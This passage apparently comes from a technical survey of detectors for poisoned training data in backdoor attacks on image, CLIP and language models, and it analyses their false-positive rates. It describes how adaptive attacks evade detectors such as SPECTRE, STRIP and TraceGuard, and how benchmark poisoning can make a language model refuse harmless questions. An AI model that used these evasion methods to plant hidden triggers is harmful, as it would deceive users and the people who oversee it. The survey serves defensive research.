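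The correctly labelled images would also weaken the backdoor, so the attacker trains on a fainter trigger than the one used at test time. In the blending version of the attack, the full trigger is a picture blended in at 20% opacity. For the training images, the researchers cut the picture into 16 pieces, applied a random half of them to each image, and lowered the opacity to 15%. Varying the pieces also keeps the poisoned images from looking too similar. A second version uses four small patches, applying one to each training image and two at full strength at test time.

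On CIFAR-10, with 150 mislabelled poisons in each attack, SPECTRE caught at least 96.4% of the poisons from six ordinary attacks, at an FPR of 0.2%. It caught 6.9% of those from the adaptive blending attack and none from the adaptive patch attack, at an FPR of 0.5%. After retraining, these two backdoors still worked 69.0% and 94.8% of the time, respectively. The rise in FPR is consistent with a detector that removes about 225 images however many poisons it catches, and so removes one more clean image for each poison it misses.

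Attackers can't keep adding correctly labelled trigger images without weakening the attack. With none, SPECTRE caught 67.3% of the fainter poisons, and the undefended ASR was 89.0%. With 150, the figures fell to 6.9% and 76.5%. With 450, SPECTRE caught no poisons, but the ASR fell to 56.5%. The correctly labelled images also hid the poisons less well when the researchers raised the number of mislabelled poisons to 1,000, because the model then learned a strong signal for the trigger anyway.

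Even in the successful attacks, the poisoned and clean images still had different distributions when the researchers used the true labels to find the flat boundary that best divides the two groups. A better decision rule was therefore available in principle, but finding it this way requires the labels.

The amount of overlap also depends on the defender's network. The 2022 experiments used a small one with 270,000 parameters. In their 2023 comparison, Qi and colleagues used a network with 11.2 million, and SPECTRE caught 90.2% of the poisons from the adaptive blending attack and 77.8% from the patch attack. They show that the larger network separates poisoned images from clean ones much more clearly. But SPECTRE's FPR was 2.0% this time, so it was evidently removing more images, which may explain part of the improvement. SPECTRE did not improve on a dataset of traffic signs, where it caught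 none of the poisons from either attack and flagged more than 3% of the clean images.

### Classes of very different sizes

Most studies use balanced datasets such as CIFAR-10. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested what happens when one class is much larger than the rest. They kept one class of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at full size and shrank the other nine. They added a patch to images from the small classes and relabelled them as the large class. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest.

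One of the detectors they tested, SCALE-UP, flags images whose predicted class stays the same when the pixel values are scaled. The detector of Pal and colleagues does the same. The second column of the table is calculated from the ratio and the number of classes.

| Imbalance ratio | Large class as a share of the data | TPR of SCALE-UP | FPR of SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 98.9% | 17.5% |
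| 10 | 53% | 100% | 56.8% |
| 100 | 92% | 100% | 84.3% |
| 200 | 96% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the rising FPR to the model's bias towards the large class. A biased model keeps predicting that class however the pixels change, so its predictions look as stable on clean images as on poisoned ones. The results support this explanation up to a ratio of 100, because the FPR stays fairly close to the large class's share of the data, as it would if SCALE-UP flagged nearly that whole class and little else. The explanation does not explain why SCALE-UP flags almost nothing at a ratio of 200.

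On CIFAR-10 the pattern was less regular. Against a patch attack, SCALE-UP's FPR was 19.3% with balanced classes, 84.3% at a ratio of 10 and 45.3% at a ratio of 100. Several other detectors failed mainly by missing poisons. Activation Clustering caught 97.8% of the patched images in the balanced dataset but none at a ratio of 200. Its FPR at that ratio was zero only because it flagged almost nothing.

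Another detector, STRIP, perturbs each image and flags it if the model's prediction stays confident. Its TPR fell from 98.5% on the balanced dataset to 18.6% at an imbalance ratio of 200, while its FPR rose from 10.3% to 20.1%. At that ratio, STRIP worked about as well as choosing images at random. According to Lin and colleagues, clean images from small classes can also produce confident predictions, which makes STRIP's threshold unreliable.

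They trace most of these failures to statistics that describe whole classes or the whole dataset. The large class dominates the overall statistics, and the small classes have too few images for good estimates, so they designed their detector to score each image separately. Imbalance also helps the attacker. On one heavily imbalanced version of MNIST, 18 poisons were enough for an ASR above 95%, so detectors had fewer poisons to find, with more opportunities for error.

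### Scores that point the wrong way

Sometimes poisoned samples even look less suspicious than clean ones. In the 2023 comparison by Qi and colleagues, STRIP caught every poison from an ordinary patch attack on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of about 10%. At a similar FPR, it caught only 0.9% of the poisons from the adaptive blending attack and 0.5% from the adaptive patch attack, while random flagging at that rate would have caught about 10%.

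*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides an even clearer case, from text. It studies attackers who poison benchmarks for language models, or training data advertised as improving benchmark scores. Two of its three attacks use a topic as the trigger. In one, any tweet about AI gets the label "negative". In the other, the model learns to refuse harmless questions on subjects such as preventing self-harm. The third, on multiple-choice questions, changes the format of the option labels.

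Wu and colleagues first tried a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Such filters treat high perplexity as suspicious, which makes sense if the attacker has inserted strange words. But here the poisoned texts had lower perplexity than the clean ones:

| Data | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUC if high values are suspicious | TPR at 5% FPR |
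|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 24.7 | 20.7 | 41% | 2.8% |
| Tweets | 233.1 | 59.0 | 10% | 0% |
| Harmless requests | 92.4 | 34.8 | 8% | 0% |

They also tried flagging samples with a high loss, using a model trained on the poisoned data for two epochs. The AUC was 2.9% for the questions and 0.0% for the other two, so almost every poisoned sample had a lower loss than every clean one. Zhao and Wressnegger looked for similarly low losses in image classifiers.

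An AUC near zero is as informative as one near 100%, because the filter can be reversed. Reversing the loss filter would raise its AUC to at least 97% on all three tasks, and reversing the perplexity filter would give about 59%, 90% and 92%. Wu and colleagues note that filtering in the opposite direction may help, but the defender has to choose a direction before knowing the attack. A filter that discards low-perplexity text would let through the strange words that the original filter was designed to catch, and its false positives would be the most predictable clean text. The defender could flag both extremes, but both would then count toward the same FPR limit.

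### Triggers and natural features

The failures described so far involve particular scores on particular attacks or datasets. Khaddaj and colleagues argue more broadly that no detector can tell a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

The reasoning assumes that the defender has only the dataset, and that the attacker may use anything as a trigger, including an ordinary object, and may leave every label correct. It also assumes that nobody has a precise description of how natural images are distributed. Robust statistics has good methods for finding corrupted points in, say, a normal distribution, but these methods rely on knowing the distribution's shape, which is unknown for photographs.

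Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photo dataset, leaving the labels correct. Models trained on the result tended to classify other images as cats once a hat was added, so the hat worked as a trigger. But a dataset with cats in hats could come either from an attacker who pasted in the hats or from people who dressed up their cats and photographed them. If the two datasets were identical, any detector would have to flag the same images in both (or flag them with the same probability, if it involves chance). It would therefore wrongly discard the same share of hat pictures from the clean dataset as it correctly removed from the attacked one.

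The experiment falls short of this ideal case. Khaddaj and colleagues call their pasted hats only somewhat realistic, though they expect that careful editing or an image generator could make them more convincing. The logical argument does not depend on the experiment, because it requires only that the two datasets could exist.

If 500 of 50,000 images contain hats, discarding them all removes 1% of the data, which many defenders would accept. But the defender doesn't know to look for hats. A detector guaranteed to catch every possible trigger would have to flag every group of images with a rare feature that predicts its label, such as antlers or tennis balls. The argument therefore rules out a detector with a high TPR against all attacks and a low FPR on all datasets, but it doesn't show how well a detector can do against the attacks people actually use.

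The obvious reply is that defenders may assume something about the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues agree, and they show that existing defences already do:

- Some assume that poisoned and clean samples separate in the internal representation, which adaptive attacks can prevent.
- Some assume that the trigger has a certain form, such as being small, which a hat need not be.
- Some assume that poisoned samples do not improve accuracy on clean data. Clean-label attacks can violate this.
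- Some assume that common features are enough for good accuracy, so that a model can safely ignore anything rare. Real datasets seem to violate this without an attacker's help.

A clean reference set also gives the defender outside knowledge. If the trusted images include cats in hats, the defender has some reason to keep similar images in the training data. But a small set contains few rare features. When Qi and colleagues reduced their reference set from 2,000 images to 250, the false positive rate of their own method on the adaptive blending attack rose from 3.5% to 21.4%.

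Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on images with some feature when the training set contains exactly $k$ other images with it, where a higher output means a more confident correct answer according to the label. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

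A backdoor does not work without poisons and works well with enough of them, so $g$ must rise steeply somewhere in between. They argue that a natural feature stronger than the backdoor would make a better trigger, and a detector would have no basis for singling out the attacker's.

To test the assumption, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each of eight attacks. Using the true labels, they found that feature strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of at least 97% in seven cases. In the eighth, which had a poison rate of 5%, the AUC was only 60.9%. Even half of the training set contained so many poisons that adding another made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. When they trained on random 30% subsets instead, the AUC rose to 99.3%.

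The detector they built on this idea works without the labels, and its AUC ranged from 74.4% to 95.5%. It was still an effective defence. After they removed the highest-scoring 10% of the images (20% in one case) and retrained, accuracy on triggered images came within about one percentage point of accuracy on clean ones. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. In the attacks with a 1.5% poison rate, at least 85% of the discarded images must have been clean, for an FPR of at least 8.6%.

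Their results also suggest that an assumption can be useful even when an attacker could in theory break it. A competing method relies on the assumption that poisoned samples do not improve clean accuracy. It restored more accuracy on triggered images than their own method in six of the eight attacks, including two clean-label ones. It did worse in the other two, which were also clean-label, by 13 points in one of them. It kept clean accuracy higher in all eight.

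A defense that assumes the training data contains a trigger will flag clean samples when there is none. An unpoisoned dataset still has a strongest feature, and a defender who removed the highest-scoring 10% of the unpoisoned CIFAR-10 training set would discard 5,000 clean images.

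## Removing a set share of the data

The simplest way to set a cut-off is to decide beforehand how many samples to remove. The defender assumes a maximum number of poisons, ranks the samples by suspicion score and removes that many from the top, plus a margin for error. Spectral Signatures, by Tran and colleagues, and SPECTRE both work this way. The choice of how many to remove largely determines the number of false positives, before any scores are computed.

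### How Spectral Signatures finds poisons

Within each class, Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which the images' internal representations vary most and scores each image by its squared distance from the class average along that direction. It squares the distance because the poisons may lie at either end, but this also gives high scores to clean images at the opposite end from the poisons. It then removes the highest-scoring images from every class, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisons. Tran and colleagues tried representations from several late layers of the network and reported results for the layer where the method removed the most poisons on average.

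The method scores images along the top direction, so it depends on the poisons determining that direction. Tran and colleagues checked this by comparing singular values, which measure the spread along each direction, before and after poisoning. In the clean class of birds, the three largest were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. After they added poisoned planes labelled as birds, the three largest were 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The new second and third values are close to the old first and second, so the poisons seem to have added a new top direction and moved the natural ones down a place. The same happened when they added poisoned cars to the class of cats.

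### When the poisons separate

Tran and colleagues give a condition under which the top direction does reveal the poisons. Let $\varepsilon$ now stand for the poisons' share of the class, which must be below one half. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average representations of the clean and poisoned images, and let $\sigma^2$ be an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

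$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

If it holds, some distance $t$ from the class average along the top direction nearly separates the clean images from the poisoned ones. Less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean images lie beyond $t$, and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned images lie within it.

The proof starts by splitting the covariance of the whole class, $\Sigma_F$, into the spread within each group and the spread between them. With $\Delta = \mu_D - \mu_W$,

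$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The first two terms together contribute at most $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The last term contributes $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ in the direction from one average to the other, which is more than $3\sigma^2$ under the condition. It contributes nothing in directions perpendicular to $\Delta$, so the top direction must point largely along $\Delta$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how many points can lie far from their own average, then bounds the overlap between the clean and poisoned samples.

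Poisons contribute less when they make up a smaller share of the class, so they must lie further from the clean images to produce the same effect. The condition requires a distance of $\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$ times $\sigma$, which is about 8 standard deviations for 500 poisons added to a class of 5,000, 11 for 250, 14 for 150 and 25 for 50. Poisons may still separate at shorter distances, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues call its constants somewhat arbitrary. But the increase in required distance explains why the method tends to fail when there are few poisons.

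A second weakness is that $\sigma^2$ has to be at least as large as the variance in the class's most variable direction. If birds vary a lot in their backgrounds, the required distance goes up, even if the poisons differ from clean birds in a respect where clean birds hardly vary.

Even when the condition holds, it limits false positives only loosely. With 250 poisons and 5,000 clean images, it guarantees that at least 239 poisons and at most 238 clean images lie beyond $t$, so poisons may make up only about half of the images there. This guarantee covers only the attacked class, and the defender does not know $t$.

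### The original results

Across the eight selected attacks with 250 poisons each, the method missed 98 of 2,000 poisons, for a TPR of 95%. The misses were concentrated in the weakest attacks:

| ASR before cleansing | Poisons left out of 250 | Poisons left out of 500 in the doubled attack |
|---|---|---|
| 74.2% | 57 | 7 |
| 83.3% | 24 | 0 |
| 88.8% | 10 | 3 |
| 89.8% | 7 | 1 |
| 97.9% or more (four attacks) | 0 | 0 |

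The number of poisoned samples left after removal falls steadily as the backdoor gets stronger. This fits the explanation that training amplifies the trigger in the representation, since a network that has only partly learned the trigger should amplify it less. Doubling the number of poisoned samples also reduced the total missed from 98 to 11, so an attacker who adds more can end up with fewer in the cleansed dataset.

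Tran and colleagues also tested whether natural variety within a class would hide the poisons. They merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class and poisoned it with cars. The method found every poison in all eight tests, so the difference between cats and dogs was evidently too small to displace the trigger from the top direction.

The paper does not report how many clean images the method removed, but the number can be calculated from the algorithm. In the attack where 57 poisoned images remained after removal, the rule removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. Of these, 193 were poisoned, so about 3,560 were clean, an FPR of 7.1%.

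### False positives that the rule forces

The same calculation works for any dataset. Suppose there are $n$ samples in $C$ classes, $k$ of them poisoned, and the defender has somehow guessed $k$ exactly. The rule removes $1.5k$ samples from each class, or $1.5kC$ in all. Of these, $\text{TPR} \cdot k$ are poisoned, and the rest must be clean:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{1.5kC - \text{TPR} \cdot k}{n - k}$$

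In the running example of 150 poisons among 50,000 images, now in ten classes, the rule removes 225 images from each class, or 2,250 in total. Even if every poison ranks above every clean image, 2,100 of the removed images are clean, an FPR of 4.2%. Only 75 of these come from the attacked class, and the other 2,025 come from the nine classes that contain no poison.

The formula reproduces the false positive rates that Qi and colleagues measured for Spectral Signatures on CIFAR-10. Their version of the rule never removes more than half of a class.

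| Attack | Poisons | TPR | FPR from the formula | FPR measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patch | 150 | 100% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Trojan, another patch attack | 150 | 18.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Adaptive patch | 150 | 1.1% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| SIG, a clean-label attack with a periodic pattern | 1,000 | 99.0% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| WaNet, which warps the image slightly | 2,500 | 87.2% | 48.0% with the cap | 48.0% |

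In the first three rows, the method goes from catching every poison to catching almost none, but the FPR barely changes. The FPR of 28.6% comes from the number of poisons and the number of classes, and better scores could not bring it below 28.5%. A reader comparing Spectral Signatures with other detectors in such a table could mistake this FPR for a sign of poor scores.

Without the cap, the forced FPR for the warping attack would be 74%. The cap prevents such a high rate by limiting how many samples the defender removes, but it also eliminates the margin. With 2,500 poisons, the uncapped rule would remove 3,750 images from a class of about 5,000.

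Dividing by $n$ turns the formula into one about the poison rate $p$:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p\,(1.5C - \text{TPR})}{1-p}$$

With perfect scores, the FPR is about 14 times the poison rate for ten classes and about 64 times for 43 classes, the number in the traffic-sign dataset that Qi and colleagues also used. They ran one attack, which gives each image its own trigger, at a poison rate of 0.3%, and Spectral Signatures had an FPR of 4.3% on CIFAR-10 and 17.8% on the traffic signs. The formula gives 19% for the traffic signs, and the cap probably accounts for the difference, because some classes of signs are small. For attacks at a poison rate of 1%, the measured FPR on the traffic signs was about 38%.

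With a thousand equally sized classes, the uncapped rule would remove the entire dataset at a poison rate of 0.067%. When the cap does not apply, precision is $\text{TPR}/(1.5C)$, so at any poison rate it cannot exceed 6.7% with ten classes or 1.6% with 43.

Qi and colleagues probably swapped the poison rates of two attacks, because the FPR is otherwise nearly the same for attacks with the same poison rate. They list a poison rate of 0.3% for the adaptive patch attack on traffic signs, which had an FPR of 25.4%, and 0.5% for the adaptive blending attack, which had an FPR of 17.9%. Other attacks had FPRs of 17.8% at a poison rate of 0.3% and 25.3% at 0.5%.

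All of this assumes that the defender knows $k$. In practice, the defender must choose a maximum, $m$, and the rule removes $1.5m$ samples per class. If $m$ is too high, the rule removes more clean data. On CIFAR-10, raising $m$ by one removes 15 more images. If $m$ is too low, the rule cannot catch all the poisons even with perfect scores, because the TPR is at most $1.5m/k$. A defender who allowed for 50 poisons when there were 150 would remove 75 images from the attacked class and leave at least half of the poisons in place.

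On an unpoisoned dataset, the FPR is $1.5mC/n$. The 15.0% that Qi and colleagues measured on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 matches an assumed maximum of 500 poisons, or a poison rate of 1%. The defender loses clean samples whether or not there is an attack, and loses more by cautiously assuming a higher maximum.

### SPECTRE and the hidden direction

SPECTRE (2021) addresses the case where the poisons differ from clean images in a direction other than the most variable one. Its designers argue that this is common. In one of their examples, the poisons overlapped completely with the clean images along the two most variable directions but separated well along two others, where the clean images varied less.

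Their remedy is whitening, a standard transformation that rescales the data to have the same variance in every direction. If the defender whitens with the covariance of the clean images alone, natural variation becomes equal in all directions, and any direction that still stands out is likely due to the poisons. The separation then depends on how far the poisons lie from the clean images relative to the clean images' spread in that direction, rather than their largest spread in any direction.

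The defender does not know which images are clean. If he estimates the covariance from all of them, the poisoned images affect the estimate, and whitening can erase the difference between poisoned and clean images. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which repeatedly discards points that make the data look less like a normal distribution and then estimates the covariance again. Its accuracy guarantee applies to normally distributed clean data and requires a sample size that grows with the square of the number of dimensions. The representations had 4,096 dimensions and each class had only 5,000 images, so SPECTRE first reduced the data to its most variable directions.

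Detection depended heavily on the number of directions kept. Keeping 20 caught 76.5% of the poisons on average but none in the worst case, because the direction that revealed the poisons was not always among the first 20. Keeping 100 caught 86.8% on average and 4% in the worst case, because the less variable directions can contain outliers that distort the robust estimate. SPECTRE tries many values and keeps the one that gives the highest average suspicion score after whitening. This caught 98.2% on average and 87.1% in the worst case.

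The suspicion score is also different. Spectral Signatures uses the top direction alone, while SPECTRE combines several. Let $\tilde{h}_i$ be the whitened representation of image $i$, and let $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ be the directions of variation in the whitened data. The score has the form

$$\tau_i = \sum_j w_j\,(\tilde{h}_i \cdot u_j)^2$$

where the weight $w_j$ is larger for directions with more variance. With equal weights, this is proportional to the squared length of $\tilde{h}_i$, which dilutes a weak signal present in only one direction. With all the weight on the top direction, it would miss poisons that spread out in many directions. In one attack with 500 poisons, the top direction after whitening was 36 degrees away from the one that joined the two averages, and scoring by it alone did not separate the groups. SPECTRE's weights lie between these extremes.

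Its designers compared it with Spectral Signatures on CIFAR-10, using a single-pixel trigger on trucks labelled as deer. Each method removed 1.5 times as many samples from the target class as there were poisoned samples.

| Poisons | ASR with no defence | Caught by Spectral Signatures | Caught by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 500 |
| 250 | 89% | 103 | 249 |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 122 |
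| 62 | 33% | 0 | 59 |
| 31 | 8% | 0 | 30 |

Spectral Signatures did much worse here at 250 poisons than in any of the eight original attacks, which suggests that its success depends heavily on the classes and trigger. At 125 poisons it removed only clean deer images, and after retraining the backdoor worked 83% of the time, more often than with no defence. Each figure comes from a single retraining run, but a rise is plausible because removing only clean images from a class increases the poisons' share of it.

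In an ablation with the same kind of trigger and 125 poisons, SPECTRE's score found none without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 when the whitening used the robust estimate. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), which adapts SPECTRE to models trained across many devices, describes a worst case for no whitening and for ordinary whitening, in which all the poisons share one identical representation. Without whitening, the poisons can sit near the centre of the clean data along the top direction, so the filter removes clean samples and the poisons' share rises. Ordinary whitening gives all directions equal variance, so the top one is effectively random and, in many dimensions, almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the poisons. The argument about ordinary whitening applies to a score based on the top direction alone. SPECTRE's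 usual score combines several directions, which may be why it still found 51 poisons with ordinary whitening.

SPECTRE also fails in some cases. When the attacker split 125 poisons among three different pixels and used all three at test time, SPECTRE found 122 of the poisons in the attack on deer but only 1 when the poisons were dogs labelled as cats. In the second case, the backdoor still worked 67% of the time, and SPECTRE's designers suspect that the network had already merged the clean and poisoned images in an earlier layer.

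SPECTRE also needs an assumed number of poisons, both for its robust estimator and to decide how many images to remove. Its designers supplied the true number. They found that removing more images than there were poisons hardly changed the share of poisons caught, so with scores this good, most of the extra half removed beyond that number is clean images. That extra half is small if the defender removes images only from the attacked class, which SPECTRE tries to identify first.

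Qi and colleagues instead applied the rule to the half of the classes that looked most suspicious. On CIFAR-10 with 150 poisons, this removes 1,125 images and gives an FPR of 2.0% with perfect scores, which matches what they measured against the simple patch attack. Both methods caught every poison in that test, so the improvement over the 4.2% of Spectral Signatures comes entirely from removing images in fewer classes.

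### Estimating how much to remove

Estimating the number from the data is an obvious improvement on assuming it. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this for the paired images and text used to train CLIP and models that answer questions about pictures. It uses publicly available CLIP encoders to convert each image and each text to a list of numbers, then finds the ten nearest neighbours of every pair by image and by text. It does not train a model on the suspect data.

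Six measurements come from these neighbours and from the wording. Two check whether pairs with similar images also have similar texts, and whether pairs with similar texts also have similar images. If an attacker has captioned pictures of dogs as bananas, their nearest neighbours by image will mostly have captions about dogs. A third measures how much similarity drops when moving from one medium to the other, and a fourth compares the neighbours reached by going through images and then texts with those reached in the opposite order. The fifth records how common the text's most frequent phrase is across the collection, and the sixth measures how much better the text would fit its image's neighbours if one phrase were removed.

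No single measurement works against every attack, so TraceGuard combines its measurements into five rankings of the pairs. It then counts how many of these rankings place each pair in their top 10%. This count, $a_i$, averages 0.5 across all pairs. For its main ranking, TraceGuard chooses one whose top pairs also rank highly in the others.

To decide how far down this ranking to cut, it tries a fixed series of shares. For each share $p$, it takes the top $p$ of the ranking and computes a contrast $c$, the average count inside the group minus the average outside. It selects the share that maximises

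$$p\,(c - 2)$$

among those with a contrast of at least 1. Multiplying by $p$ rewards larger groups, but subtracting 2 penalises them once they start to include pairs with low counts.

In an invented example of how this finds a boundary, a collection of 100,000 pairs contains 2,000 that all five rankings place in the top 10%, and the next 3,000 pairs in the main ranking have a count of 1.

| Share removed | Average count inside | Average count outside | $p\,(c-2)$ |
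|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0 | 0.45 | 0.025 |
| 2% | 5.0 | 0.41 | 0.052 |
| 5% | 2.6 | 0.39 | 0.011 |

The 2% share comes out best in the calculation. If the 2,000 pairs are the poisons, the defender has found how many there are without assuming a number beforehand. But the pairs could equally be product listings that share a template, and the calculation would give the same result.

A refinement step then looks for phrases that are common in the selected group but rare elsewhere, and forms an alternative group from all the pairs that contain them. This can add poisoned pairs that ranked below the cut-off and drop clean pairs that ranked above it. If the attack repeats no text, TraceGuard looks for a sharp drop in the measurements near the top of a ranking. TraceGuard then removes the qualifying alternative with the highest contrast, or the original group if none qualifies. Moving the cut-off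 along a single ranking cannot raise the TPR and lower the FPR at the same time. On one attack, refinement and final selection did both, raising the TPR from 5.0% to 100% and lowering the FPR from 20.1% to 4.4%.

### How well the estimate works

Over 19 attacks, TraceGuard had a mean TPR of 98.4% and a mean FPR of 5.4%. Its TPR was at least 90% for every attack, and its FPR ranged from zero for three attacks to 16.2% for one. Of the three other filters, the one with the highest TPR uses a language model to look for mismatches between image and text. It had a mean TPR of 46.9% and a mean FPR of 23.0%.

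To test whether the adaptive share mattered, Li and colleagues replaced it with a fixed 5% on five of the attacks. After retraining, the backdoors worked between 59% and 100% of the time, compared with at most 3.2% for the full method. When the researchers raised the poison rate of BadCLIP++, an attack on CLIP, to 20%, the backdoor worked 97.6% of the time with the fixed 5% and 4.0% with the adaptive share. The fixed share was bound to fail in this test because removing 5% of the data can remove at most a quarter of the poisons.

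Removing the right number of samples is not enough if they are the wrong ones. Another version averaged the six measurements into one ranking and removed as many pairs as TraceGuard would have. The five backdoors still worked between 24% and 100% of the time. Averaging seems to hide an attack that stands out in only one measurement.

Adapting the share does not help when the measurements fail to pick out the poisons. In the BadCLIP++ test, Li and colleagues tried four poison rates between zero and 5%, and TraceGuard missed the poisons at all of them. This is a serious limitation, because an attacker would normally prefer a low rate, and one who poisons a web-scale collection may have no other option. The test covered only one attack, so TraceGuard may detect others at these rates.

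An attacker who knows the method can also avoid it by varying the wording. Using two alternative phrasings of the target text reduced the TPR for one attack to 12.7%. Varying the text alone did not hide BadCLIP++, but varying the images as well, with four phrasings, reduced the TPR to 1%. This also cut the ASR without a defense from 87% to 8%.

Li and colleagues also ran TraceGuard on collections with no poison. It removed 5% to 10% of each single-source collection and 20% of one that mixed several sources. Losses of 5% to 10% are well within the range of FPRs under attack, so the amount removed does not reliably show whether a collection was poisoned. These losses occur partly because TraceGuard always removes at least the smallest share in its series, even if no share reaches the required contrast. Several of the rankings also share measurements, so a clean pair that is unusual in one respect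 can rank highly in more than one of them.

The mixed collection may have fared worst because each source has its own style of picture and caption, which creates groups of similar pairs even without an attacker. Removing these pairs would affect some sources more than others, and Li and colleagues warn that filtering sources at different rates could change the composition of the remaining data.

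## Picking out the attacked class before removing samples

Most of the clean images that Spectral Signatures discards come from classes with no poison in them. A defender who knew which class the attacker had targeted could remove samples only from that class. Class screening tries to identify the attacked classes first, then flags samples only in those.

In the running example, a detector that catches all 150 poisons and flags 5% of the clean images in every class discards about 2,490 clean images. If it examined only the attacked class, one of ten, it would discard about 250, and its precision would rise from 5.7% to about 38%. With a hundred equally sized classes, it would discard about 25. Qi and colleagues screen classes in their own method for this reason. On an unpoisoned dataset, successful screening flags no class, so no clean images are lost. But if screening misses the attacked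 class, every poison stays in the training data.

### Splitting each class in two

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes an early method of this kind, called Activation Clustering. A backdoored network labels a real speed-limit sign "speed limit" because it looks like one, but labels a poisoned stop sign "speed limit" because it looks like a stop sign with a patch. The activity inside the network should therefore differ between the two, even though the output is the same.

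The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records the last hidden layer's activations for every training sample and compresses them to ten numbers per sample. The defender then splits each class into two groups with 2-means clustering, which places two centres so that the samples lie as close as possible to their nearest centre.

2-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender needs a way to tell whether the split is suspicious. Chen and colleagues tried three tests on ten classes of digits, traffic signs and film reviews, each with and without poison:

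| Test | With poison | Without poison |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller group's share of the class | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score (how distinct the two groups are) | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Reclassification ratio | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 315 |

The size test separated the two cases by a single percentage point, and no silhouette threshold separated them completely. In the third test, which worked best, the defender retrains without the suspect group and then classifies that group with the new model. Clean samples should mostly get their own label, while poisoned ones should get the label of the class they came from. The defender divides the number of samples that get their own label by the number that get the source class's label, and a ratio below one suggests poison. This test requires an extra training run for each group, and it probably does not work on clean-label attacks,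 because those poisoned samples do belong to the target class.

### Groups that are too small or too large

Poison made up at least 9% of the attacked class in all ten cases. With less, 2-means may split the class along some natural difference instead. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisons' share of the class, $\Delta$ the distance between the clean and poisoned averages, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the clean activations in their most variable direction. Splitting off the poisons lowers the average squared distance to the nearest centre by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$. Cutting a normally distributed clean class in half lowers it by about $0.64\sigma^2$. Ignoring the compression step, 2-means therefore finds the poisons only if roughly

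$$\Delta > \sigma\sqrt{\frac{0.64}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}$$

This is 2.2 standard deviations when poison makes up 15% of the class, but 4.7 when it makes up 3%.

In the 2023 comparison by Qi and colleagues, Activation Clustering caught no poisons in six of eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, yet flagged between 2.8% and 5.6% of the clean images. The number of images that Spectral Signatures removed in the same tests implies that each of these six attacks used 150 poisons, about 3% of the target class. In the three attacks with 1,000 poisons or more, Activation Clustering caught at least 93%. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 its FPR was 3.5%, equivalent to discarding 35% of one clean class. It probably also discarded a large part of one clean class in the failed runs.

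Of the six zeros, the one for Trojan, a patch attack, is doubtful. Qi and colleagues also report that its ASR fell from 99.9% to 1.7% after retraining, which could hardly happen if every poisoned sample were still in the training data.

Detection can also fail when there is too much poison. In *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, or 5% for clean-label attacks, so that poisons made up about half of the target class. Activation Clustering caught none of them in any of the ten attacks with a single target class. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the high poison rate caused this, because the method relies on poisons forming the smaller group.

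The tool in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* makes this expectation explicit. It flags the smaller group only if it holds at most 35% of the class. It then averages this flag with the sample's rank under Spectral Signatures. If the attacker relabels images from other classes, the poisons' share of the target class is

$$\frac{p}{q+p}$$

where $p$ is the poison rate and $q$ is the class's original share of the dataset. On CIFAR-10, a poison rate of 5% puts this share at 33%, just under the limit, and the clustering step caught 96% of the poisons. A rate of 10% puts it at 50%, the case in which the tool flagged nothing, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. The Spectral Signatures ranking did not help, because its AUC had dropped to 54.5% for reasons the paper could not explain.

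If the two groups match the clean and poisoned images, the limit takes effect at a poison rate of 5.4% with ten equally sized classes. With a hundred classes it takes effect at 0.54%, so a fairly ordinary attack with a poison rate of 1% would go unnoticed.

The same limit also causes false positives. In five training runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 that differed only in random seed, the clustering step flagged 1,731 images (3.46%) in one run, 1,499 (3.00%) in another and none in the other three. The paper does not explain why, but each count could be the smaller group of a single class that fell below the limit, at 34.6% and 30.0% of the class's 5,000 images. Two of the clean classes that Chen and colleagues tested also split 70/30. Raising the limit to catch heavily poisoned classes would therefore flag more clean ones.

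### Comparing classes with each other

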